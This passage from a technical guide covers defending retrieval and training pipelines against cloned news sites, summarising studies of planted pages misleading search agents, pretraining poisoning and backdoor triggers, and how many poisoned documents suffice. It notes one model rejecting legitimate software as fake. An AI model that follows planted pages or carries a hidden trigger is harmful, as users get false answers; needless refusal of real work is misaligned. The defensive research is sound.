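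The opposite policy is to distrust every unknown site. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a search system that looked up each domain in the ratings from Lin and colleagues and scored unlisted domains 0.0. One of its filters required a score of at least 0.7. That filter is in effect an allowlist, so it would exclude the clone but also the Northport Lantern, the former Courier reporters' new paper.

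Which policy is better depends on how many unfamiliar sites are fake and how much harm each mistake does. If p is the share of fakes, F the harm from admitting one and L the loss from refusing a genuine site, refusing them all is better when

p × F > (1 − p) × L

Suppose that a tenth of unfamiliar local papers are fake. In a search index, one fake article can determine an answer, so the harm from admitting a fake paper (F) might be 20 times the loss from refusing a real one (L). The expected harm from admitting an unfamiliar paper is then 2L and the expected loss from refusing it is 0.9L, so it is better to refuse. In a training corpus, one article has far less effect, so F might be only twice L. The expected harm from admitting the paper is then 0.2L, and it is better to admit it. These ratios are invented, and L would be much higher on subjects with few other sources.

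A builder who doesn't want to treat all new sites alike can start each one with a low score and let it improve. One simple formula treats the site as if it already had 20 checked articles, of which 30% were accurate:

score = (6 + accurate articles) / (20 + articles checked)

The fake Courier would quickly reach 0.93 through its copied articles. The builder can prevent this by using the deduplication clusters to check only articles that don't also appear on another site. That leaves the bridge story, and if a check finds it false, the fake Courier's score is 6/21, or 0.29. The Lantern would reach 0.7 after 27 accurate articles of its own. The Kalamazoo Beacon, with 16 articles about one candidate, would score 0.61 even if all of them were accurate, but its operator could pass 0.7 by publishing more.

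### Labelling text instead of deleting it

A builder who is unsure about a source could keep its text and tell the model where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", in front of every document during the first 90% of training. The model had to predict the document but not the address. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so the model would also work without them. A model trained without this final stage averaged 50.3 on ten tests that included no addresses, compared with 55.7 for a model trained in the usual way on the same amount of text.

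With it, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. A model trained in the usual way needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they found gains across four model sizes and three corpora.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) later reported a similar result. Training with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not speed up training in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and subject labels do help if they are detailed enough. This fits with Gao and colleagues' test, in which detailed topic labels such as "Technology leader biography" worked about as well as addresses.

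The method can also make a model perform worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined the effect using artificial languages. Labels improved performance when the prompt was long, but could reduce it when the prompt was short, as many chatbot questions are, and gave the model little from which to infer what kind of text it was reading.

These studies measure general ability, not whether labelling a falsehood makes a model less likely to treat it as true. Some evidence suggests that it might. Gao and colleagues' model scored 53.6% on common-sense questions when they put the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, in front of them, and 60.9% when they used the address of a trivia site. The model had evidently learned to associate different kinds of text with different sites. But people rarely put an address in front of a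 question, and these results don't show that a model would then leave out what it had learned from the fake Courier.

A lookalike domain could also turn the label into an advantage for the forger. Gao and colleagues tested real, invented and scrambled addresses, but not lookalikes. When they put invented addresses suited to each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, in front of the questions, the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model gained only 0.1. This is a small difference from a single run, but it suggests that a model may respond to the words in an address it has never seen. If so, it might treat northportcourier-news.example much like the Courier.

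Scrambling the addresses may prevent this. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with its own random string, the model still scored 56.7, so it only needed labels showing which documents came from the same site. With random strings, the Courier and its clone would have unrelated labels, and the clone's reputation would depend on its own documents. The builder would have to scramble each domain as a whole, because scrambling it word by word would leave "northport" and "courier" recognisable in both.

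A builder could test this by training three small models on the same invented facts, attributed to a trusted site in the first, a lookalike in the second and an unrelated new domain in the third. If the second model repeated the facts nearly as often as the first, and the third repeated them much less often, the lookalike would have inherited the trusted site's reputation. Repeating the experiment with scrambled addresses would show whether scrambling removes the lookalike's advantage. The test questions should not include an address, since most people would ask without one.

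## Weighing sources when a model answers from search results

A fake page in a retrieval index may not influence an answer if the model gives it little weight. That weight depends partly on the source's name. Experiments published in 2026 show that models usually give more weight to sources with respectable names, which impersonators borrow or invent.

### What a source's name does to a model

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models pairs of tables about a fictional person, building or event. The two tables differed in a single value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the right one. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed each table to a source and measured the change:

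preference for A's source = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

They ran all 7,440 pairs in both orders, because many models favour a table based on its position. Overall, the models ranked governments first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts. All 13 gave more weight to a table from any of these sources than to one marked "No source available".

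The researchers invented the newspapers too, by putting fictional towns into common masthead patterns such as "The [town] Herald". No model could have known these papers' records, so a name that sounded like a newspaper was enough to earn some trust. The models also favoured papers with a larger stated circulation, which any forger can claim, and most of them slightly favoured a paper from the same place as the subject. This is good evidence that an invented outlet like the Northport Evening Ledger gains some trust from its name. It is weak evidence about clones, since none of the names imitated a particular publisher. The models also had only the source to go on when choosing, which probably makes names look more important than they are in ordinary search.

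Repetition could overturn the models' ranking of sources. When the researchers showed one table from a government and two identical tables from different social media accounts, every model switched to the social media value, with an average shift of 33.9 points. Repeating a table from the same account shifted the preference by 30.0 points, although it added no new source. Naming both accounts above a single table shifted it by only 6.2 points, so the models were mostly responding to repeated text. An instruction to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79.2%.

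An auditor can't rely on asking a model which sources it finds credible. Schuster and colleagues also asked this, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real publishers. The researchers gave each model two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another. When the researchers replaced the names with web addresses or social media handles, many models ranked the outlets in much the same order, provided the address or handle resembled the name.

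A model's preference for a publisher could disappear when the publisher appeared under its handle instead of its full name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The models seem to recognise a publisher partly by the letters in its name, and a lookalike domain has nearly the same letters. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this. They didn't test lookalike domains, so their warning is a reasonable inference from their results.

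One experiment tested how false attribution affects the news articles that models choose. For each of 3,855 news events, each model chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Swapping the outlets' names changed the models' choices, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. This resembles a blog crediting its own story to Reuters, except that the articles in the experiment were real and only the outlet names were false.

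The third set of experiments measured how often a source's name outweighs its content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, using 4,822 requests. They first identified which sites each model preferred when two results met the same requirements. They then examined pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects). With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

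To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers swapped the labels on pairs of results and left the text unchanged. Every model selected the same text more often under a preferred label. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. A few of the smaller differences for hotels could be due to chance.

Hiding the sources in complete lists of search results had a smaller effect, lowering the preference for favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and raising the score of avoided sites by 5.9. These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary search, where results differ in many ways besides their source. In most models, the web address accounted for over 80% of the effect and the site's name in the text added little.

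Song and colleagues didn't include news, and their false labels were the names of real sites, not imitations. Their label swap is most relevant to a pipeline that mislabels sources by accident. If software labels a passage with the name on the masthead, it will attribute the clone's text to the Northport Courier, and the model will be more likely to use it.

Developers can control which source names a model sees, but they can't make it ignore those names by asking it to. They could label each passage with its registrable domain and the result of the ownership check, and mask the masthead if the check fails. Masking every masthead would be simpler, but it would remove a useful reason for the model to prefer the real Courier to an anonymous blog.

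### Tests with planted pages

In these tests, researchers added false pages to stored or simulated search results, which avoided the need to publish fakes on the live web, and then examined the answers.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 300 test cases for *SAFESEARCH*, 60 for each of five dangers, including misinformation and hidden instructions to the model. In each case, they added one generated page after five genuine results. They tested 17 models in three designs. In the simplest, the system searches once with the user's own words. In the second, the model decides whether to search and what to search for, up to three times. The third, a "deep research" design, divides the question into parts, searches, reviews the results and searches again.

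GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of runs with the simplest design, 77.8% when it controlled its own searches and 57.4% with deep research. For misinformation alone, the rates were 96.7%, 90.6% and 77.2%. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling its own searches, at 4.6% across all five dangers. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept a case only if Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered safely without the planted page but was misled by it.

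GPT-4.1-mini failed less often when it was required to keep searching. Its failure rate was 74.3% when it could make up to nine searches and choose when to stop, and 36.7% when it had to make all nine. But the planted page appeared only in the first search, so all later results were clean, whereas a network of fake papers might appear in several searches.

Dong and colleagues also tried two defences. Warning the model about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. When another model screened the results first, the failure rate fell by about half, although the screening caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. It mostly caught pages that were easy to recognise as unreliable, so a careful clone would probably get through more often. The main results are divided by type of danger and don't show whether pages posing as reputable outlets were more successful.

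In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted pages recommending an invented product or service. The forged pages included studies from fictional institutions and articles from fictional news sites. The researchers ruled out impersonating real institutions, so the test does not cover clones of real outlets.

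The table shows the share of answers that recommended the invented product. In the "citation chain", a review cites a supposed authority and a forum post cites both. The last column also includes attacks that hid text in a page or its search summary, and these attacks rarely worked.

| Model | One forged authority | Three sites that agree | Citation chain | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
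| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini models did badly and GPT-5.4-mini did well. In NPR's October test, ChatGPT cited the fake newspapers and Gemini didn't. These results are compatible because NPR tested finished products, each with its own way of choosing pages, while Chen and colleagues put the fakes at the top of every model's results. A selective search system may protect a model that is easily misled, but even a more sceptical model can fail if its search returns nothing better.

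Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product 39% of the time when it saw one fake site, 55% when it saw two different ones that agreed, and 77% when it saw three. Showing it copies of a single page made almost no difference, and neither did moving the fake sites down the list. The result for copies seems to conflict with *Whose Facts Win?*, which found a strong effect of repetition. One likely reason is that the models in that paper saw only three tables, two of them identical, while Gemini saw up to ten results, most of them genuine.

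A longer safety instruction helped, but not enough. It told the model to rank sources by quality, check that domains were authentic, and accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it. Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 20.1% to 12.9%, and MiniMax M2.7's from 17.4% to 6.1%. Three fake sites appear to meet the requirement for independent sources unless the model can find out who runs them.

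Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a perfect score, also rejected real software. In a separate test, the researchers asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real assistant program, without planting any fakes. Claude gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions sensibly. When the researchers planted fakes, Claude rejected all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended all of them and gave the commands to install them. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but a developer who measured only resistance to fakes would have missed Claude's failures.

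Zhang and Stadie's *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested systems that read news to forecast share prices, elections, sports and economic figures. For each question, they wrote one article about an invented event in the style of a news agency, without naming a real outlet or journalist. When they placed it among five passages, it reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way. Without the article, 17% reversed between two runs of the same system. With the article, the rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20.

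Any new article might change a forecast, so the researchers also tested genuine articles. These changed the decision in 22% of share-price runs, compared with 64% for the invented articles.

They then put the article in the archive and let each system search for it. A system that searched once retrieved it in 17% of runs. Their reconstructions of two working forecasting systems, which run many searches, retrieved it in 88% and 90%. More searching made exposure more likely here because the fake was available to every search, whereas in *SAFESEARCH* it disappeared after the first. The wider searches also diluted the article with more genuine text. One of the two reconstructions reversed 33% of its opposing forecasts, the same share as the system that searched once. The fake caused most of the reconstruction's reversals, but most of the single-search system's were ordinary variation between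 runs.

Four models were poor at judging passages one at a time. They flagged 98% of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Given one fabricated passage and four genuine ones, a filter built on those judgments would almost always remove the fake, but it would also remove nearly two of the genuine passages on average. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of the five was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. A working system can't provide that hint, because nobody knows in advance whether any of the passages are fake.

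### Weighting passages by reliability

In reliability-weighted retrieval, the search system uses source scores before the model sees any text. It looks up each page's registrable domain in its table of scores, combines that score with the page's relevance to the question, and passes the highest-ranked passages to the model. A simple formula is

rank score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × reliability

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the source counts.

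Suppose a resident asks about the harbour bridge. The clone's bridge story has a relevance of 0.90, but its domain has a reliability score of only 0.30. The Courier's report on the inspection has a relevance of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.90. With a reliability weight of λ = 0.1, the clone leads by 0.84 to 0.81. With λ = 0.3, the Courier leads by 0.83 to 0.72. The order changes when λ is about 0.14, so a weight that looks reasonable may be too small to change the ranking.

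Looking up the reliability score by masthead would give the clone 0.90 as well, and with λ = 0.3 the clone would rank first again.

Weighting changes the order of the passages but doesn't remove any. If the Courier blocks the crawler, the next best result might be an engineering institute's general page about bridge inspections, with a relevance of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.95. The clone would still come first, with a score of 0.72 to the page's 0.57. In a data void, the system therefore also needs a minimum reliability, and must be able to return nothing if no passage meets it.

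The scores can also count as votes when passages disagree. If sources make mistakes independently and a source is right with probability p, the best weight for its vote on a yes-or-no question is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A newspaper that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, while a site that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The newspaper therefore outweighs five such sites, but six of them outweigh it, with a combined weight of 2.43. That is fair if six people investigated separately, but wrong if one person wrote all six pages.

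### Answering from each passage separately

A model that reads ten passages together can let one vivid falsehood influence how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, avoids this by isolating the passages and combining the answers afterwards. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. The search system retrieves k passages and puts each in a separate prompt with the user's question.
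2. The model answers from that passage alone, or says that the passage doesn't contain an answer.
3. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and counts them.
4. It returns the answer with the most support, or declines if the result is too close.

A false passage can now corrupt only its own answer. This makes it possible to guarantee the result, provided that the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit. Suppose that, without an attack, the right answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. If an attacker replaces c passages, the worst outcome is that the right answer loses c votes and the runner-up gains c. The right answer still wins if

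n₁ − n₂ > 2c

If ten genuine passages all agree, the system can tolerate the corruption of four. If they split 7 to 3, it can tolerate the corruption of only one. If only one of the ten mentions the bridge inspection, that passage decides the answer by one vote to none.

Putting each passage in its own prompt also makes some questions harder to answer. If one article gives the date of an inspection and another names the engineer on duty that day, the model can't tell from either article alone who was on duty during the inspection. Putting a few passages in each prompt helps, but then a single fake can corrupt a whole group. Using separate prompts for ten passages also takes ten model calls instead of one.

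Zhang and Stadie tested a version that splits the archive before searching. Each run can retrieve only from its own part, and the system reports the median of the forecasts. With nine parts, for example, an attacker would have to corrupt five forecasts to push the median beyond the range of the uncorrupted ones. The method stopped an attack that used one article, but it failed against rewritten copies because they could end up in different parts.

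### Six passages from one operator

All these limits are on the number of corrupted passages, and one operator can supply as many as there is room for. Suppose the search for the bridge inspection returns ten passages. Six come from sites that look unrelated but share a hidden operator, and they say the inspection was forged. Four come from independent reporters and say it was genuine. In a simple majority vote, the false claim wins 6 to 4.

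If the system knows who runs the sites, it can give each operator one vote. The same passages then yield one vote for the false story and four for the true one, and the system doesn't have to decide which is more believable.

The correction depends on finding the links, through shared articles, templates and registration records, before anyone asks the question. It can also be partly right:

| Passages and what the system knows | Plain vote, false to true | Vote by operator, false to true |
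|---|---|---|
| Six false, all linked, and four independent | 6 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| The same ten, but only four of the six linked | 6 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| The same ten, but only three of the six linked | 6 to 4 | 4 to 4 |
| Six false, all linked, and four true articles from one newspaper group | 6 to 4 | 1 to 1 |
| Six false, all linked, and no independent passages | 6 to 0 | 1 to 0 |

The system needs to connect only four of the six sites to give the truth a majority. Connecting three produces a tie.

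The fourth row shows the opposite danger, since a single vote for four newspapers with one owner may undercount them. One vote is right if they all printed the same agency report, but too few if each sent its own reporter. Ownership is only a proxy for how many people checked the facts separately. The deduplication records can help, since four nearly identical articles should count once even if the newspapers have different owners.

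In the last row, neither vote helps. Grouping the sites by operator reduces the votes for the false claim from six to one, but no site contradicts it. The system could require support from two operators before it states a claim as fact. It would then decline to repeat the forged bridge story, but also any true story that only one paper reported. Users would probably accept this omission more readily for a criminal accusation than for the date of a school concert, so the threshold could depend on how much harm a false answer would do.

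Grouping sites by operator can help even if the system doesn't hold a formal vote. The system can show the model one passage from each operator, so that six linked sites don't look like six independent sources. Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest that its failure rate would fall from 77% to about 39% if merging three linked sites had the same effect as planting only one. That would be a large improvement, but the model would still need other protection against single fake pages.

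### Combining the defences

Zhang and Stadie tested a layered defence that divides the archive into parts and has a model screen the passages in each part before the separate forecasts are made.

| Defence | What it stopped | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by a model | One invented article | A genuine article with one altered figure |
| Separate parts and a median | One invented article | Rewritten copies |
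| Both together | Both of those attacks, with four articles | Sixteen altered copies |

The combination needed 48 model calls, compared with one for the simple forecaster. It also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the forecasting decisions when there was no attack. Some of those decisions would have changed on a second run anyway, but losing that much genuine news is a serious drawback for a system meant to read it.

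Dividing the archive also requires control of the index, which developers who use an outside search engine don't have. They can still separate the ten results after they arrive, but they can't influence how many are fake.

The screening failed on altered articles because nearly everything in them was true. A clone that changes "passed" to "failed" in a Courier report has the same advantage. The ownership check ignores the text and works on results from any search engine, so it should come first:

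1. During indexing, or as soon as outside results arrive, the software records each page's registrable domain, its known operator and any publisher it claims to be.
2. It drops pages that claim a listed publisher but fail the ownership check, with exceptions for agency reports and quotations.
3. It ranks the rest by relevance and reliability, and keeps one or two passages from each operator.
4. The model answers separately from each operator's passages, and the software counts the answers.
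5. If too few operators support an answer, the system declines, or attributes the claim to its source by domain instead of masthead.

The first two steps are table lookups and text matching, so they require little computation. The fourth requires much more, and a developer could reserve it for questions on which the passages disagree or all come from unfamiliar sites. A model could screen passages between the third and fourth steps, but given the error rates that Zhang and Stadie measured, it would be safer to search again when the model flags a passage than to delete the passage.

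An invented outlet like the Northport Evening Ledger still passes the ownership check, and grouping by operator weakens it only if someone has already linked it to sister sites. If it has no sister sites and nobody else has written about the bridge, the only remaining safeguards are the Ledger's low reliability score and the rule that one operator isn't enough.

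## Testing the whole pipeline with planted fakes

A builder who has added all these checks still doesn't know how many fakes get past them together. Each stage changes what the next one receives, so separate test results can't simply be combined. The builder can find out by planting fakes in a private copy of the pipeline and counting how many come out at the end. HALFLIFE, which Graf and colleagues published in July 2026, is a good starting point because it measures the losses at each stage.

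### How HALFLIFE works

HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities together: that a planted comment gets onto a page, that the crawler and text extractor capture it, and that it survives the filters. The planted comments were questions with answers and averaged 37.5 words.

| Step | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | The crawled page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Captured | The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
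| Rule filters | The page passes blocklists and rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filter | Software classifies the page as English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | The page scores above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |

The last three shares make up the third factor:

P(not filtered) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, so the figure calculated from the published factors is safer to use.

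Both figures assume an attacker could post on every page with comments. In a larger sample of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 (23%) had a form that accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators would also delete some comments before a crawler arrived, but the researchers couldn't measure this without posting on live sites.

Looking at each stage separately can show that fakes can't get through by a particular route. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. If a tester had inserted advert text after extraction, the filters might have passed much of it, and the test would have measured a danger that doesn't exist. Testers should therefore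 insert fakes at the start of the pipeline.

Some builders add another stage in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. When the researchers tested this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while random characters survived in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore protects against gibberish much better than it protects against fluent lies.

### The formula for a site the attacker owns

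The 0.13% is for comments on honest pages. For an impersonated site such as the clone of the Northport Courier, the chance of placing text is 1, and the crawler's visit, the ownership check and deduplication become separate factors:

P(include) = P(crawled) × P(captured) × P(not blocked) × P(kept in deduplication) × P(passes text filters)

Each factor applies only to pages that passed the previous step. No published test has measured any of the five factors for cloned newspapers in a full pipeline.

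| Factor | Nearest evidence | Likely difference for a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled | 3 of 8 sites that served junk to crawlers | Lower if nobody links to the clone |
| Captured | 71.9% of planted comments | Higher, since extraction is meant to keep articles |
| Not blocked | Checks against lists of known clones | Depends on whether the publisher is on the reference list |
| Kept in deduplication | Calculations from MinHash settings | Depends on whether the original is in the crawl |
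| Passes text filters | 5.5% of pages with planted comments | Higher for newspaper prose in English |

The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who checked eight websites that Reddit users had identified as serving generated junk to crawlers. Common Crawl had stored junk from three of them, with 564 different documents in the first half of 2026. With so few sites checked, the true share of such sites whose junk was stored could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

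For the last row, an English-language clone would rarely fail the language filter. If its articles passed the other two filters at the same rates as the pages with comments, about 13.6% of them (0.288 × 0.471) would get through. That would be 27 of the clone's 201 articles, but the false bridge story would have only about a one-in-seven chance of being among them.

Deduplication did not affect survival in the comment tests, but it could determine whether a site made up almost entirely of copied articles survives. A tester who reused HALFLIFE's factors unchanged would omit the stage that matters most for such a site.

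A rebuilt pipeline can also be checked against a released corpus. Zhang and colleagues found the Nepenthes page in the parts of FineWeb built from two crawls, which had captured 36 pages from the same tarpit. Their copy of the FineWeb pipeline had kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to survive. This match is only weak evidence that the copy filters like the original, because one page out of 36 is compatible with any survival rate from under 0.1% to about 15%.

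### From survival to effect

A fake that survives may still have no effect on the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a hidden trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

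A false belief may be harder to plant than a hidden trigger. Nothing else in a corpus contradicts an invented trigger, but a lie about Boeing competes with everything else written about the company. A false story about an obscure bridge inspection may be easier to plant than the Boeing lie, since few other documents mention the inspection, but the experiment didn't test that.

Graf and colleagues did test beliefs, by planting preferences between rival firms in training data. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and multiplying that share by the size of the training set gives the amount of planted text each model was trained on.

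| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training text | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
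| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Models trained on similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts, even when the text was ten times more diluted in one model's training data than in the other's. This suggests that the absolute amount may matter more than the share of the training data for beliefs too, at least before instruction tuning. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much bigger ones. The bridge story has roughly 750 tokens, so even seven repetitions would be far below the smallest dose in the table.

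Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. The paper gives the result for the two largest as under 15%, but at the lower doses the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 18% and 21%. When the planted text had no labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which makes it more like ordinary prose, instruction tuning removed all of that model's 18.2-point shift.

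Later work on hidden triggers suggests the opposite. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a trigger in 0.1% of the pretraining text and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) still produced the harmful command at least once on 13.1% of prompts, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 92.7%. That 0.1% is a very large dose, amounting to 100 million tokens. In a single run with a less effective trigger and only 2,500 planted documents, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts.

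The threshold also varies between attacks. In *SilentCall* (2026), which tested fine-tuning instead of pretraining, a hidden behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. It became common with about 1,000 or more. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), further training on clean preference data deactivated a trigger planted during fine-tuning. A builder therefore can't treat 250 documents as a safe limit or a guarantee of harm. A test should report how many fakes survive on each subject, as well as their survival rate.

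Some builders will also want to train a small model on the surviving text to see what it learns, but asking only about the planted fact can miss the damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the models' 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

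The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than a fake would in a web corpus, so the rate of false assertions can't be applied to pretraining. But the experiment does show how to test a model for a planted claim indirectly. Most of the prompts asked for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires without mentioning arson, and those produced 13 of the 15 false assertions.

### Planting the fakes

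The test needs a closed copy of the pipeline with the same software, lists and thresholds as the real one. Nothing goes on the live web, and the output goes into storage that no training run can read. Each planted fake should be a complete crawl record, with an address, redirects, a fetch time and the original page, plus simulated registration records, because a text file alone would skip every check that depends on the address.

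Testers should get permission from real publishers before imitating them. Without permission, they can invent publishers, add them to the copy's reference list and supply genuine articles for the clones to copy. The crawl should include the originals for only half of the clones, because many newspapers now block crawlers. Testers should store the label that identifies a planted fake in a field that the filters can't read.

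Each kind of fake also needs honest sites that resemble it:

| Planted fake | Honest match |
|---|---|
| Clone of a newspaper on the reference list | Library or archive with old articles from the same newspaper |
| Clone of a newspaper missing from the list | Small newspaper that prints mostly agency reports |
| Single invented outlet | New local newsroom of the same age |
| Network of invented outlets | Newspaper group with one template for all its titles |
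| Lapsed domain or forgotten subdomain under a new holder | Newspaper that has changed its owner or host |
| False credit to a news agency | Genuine customer of that agency |

The honest sites should be real, and someone should confirm that with their owners. The sites should also match the fakes in language, article length, age and number of incoming links. Otherwise, a filter that rejects everything new and obscure would seem excellent at detecting fakes.

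Suppose a tester plants one article from each of 300 fake sites and includes one from each of 300 honest sites. These results are invented:

| Stage | Fakes left | Honest articles left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 291 | 288 |
| Ownership check | 171 | 285 |
| Deduplication | 140 | 262 |
| Text filters | 21 | 39 |

Only 7% of the fakes survived. But the text filters kept 15% of both the fakes that reached them and the honest articles, so they didn't distinguish between the two. The ownership check did much better, removing 120 fakes and wrongly removing three honest articles. If the builder later loosened the text filters to collect more data, the number of surviving fakes could rise to 140.

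The text filters also leave few planted fakes for testing the later stages, so a tester should run every fake through each stage separately as well as through the whole pipeline.

### When no fakes survive

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the true survival rate is p and each plant is independent, the chance that all n plants fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with no survivors, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

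(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.010

If none of n planted fakes survives, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For a test with 300 plants, that limit is about 1%, which could mean 400 surviving documents from a network as large as the 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 plants with no survivors.

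The 1% limit applies to all six kinds of plant combined. If the 300 plants include 50 of each kind and none of the 50 lapsed domains survives, the survival rate for lapsed domains could still be nearly 6%. A single survivor among all 300 would raise the overall limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Planted articles from the same site aren't independent tests. Suppose 300 articles are spread evenly across 30 sites. An ownership check accepts or rejects a whole site, so the tester has run only 30 trials of that check. Even if it rejects every site, the true rate at which fake sites pass could still be almost 10%. Generating all 300 articles from one template creates the same problem for the text filters. Testers should count sites when measuring checks that act on sites, and use several writers or models to produce the text.

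The removal rate for honest sites needs an error margin too. If a stage wrongly removes 15 of 300, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Testers should report the rate for new publishers separately, because an average that includes established publishers can hide a much higher rate among new ones.

### A second round with informed testers

The first round tests the pipeline against fakes made without knowledge of how it works. A real impersonator may know more, since the builders of open corpora publish their filters. So in the second round, testers should know which checks the pipeline runs and which of their first fakes were caught.

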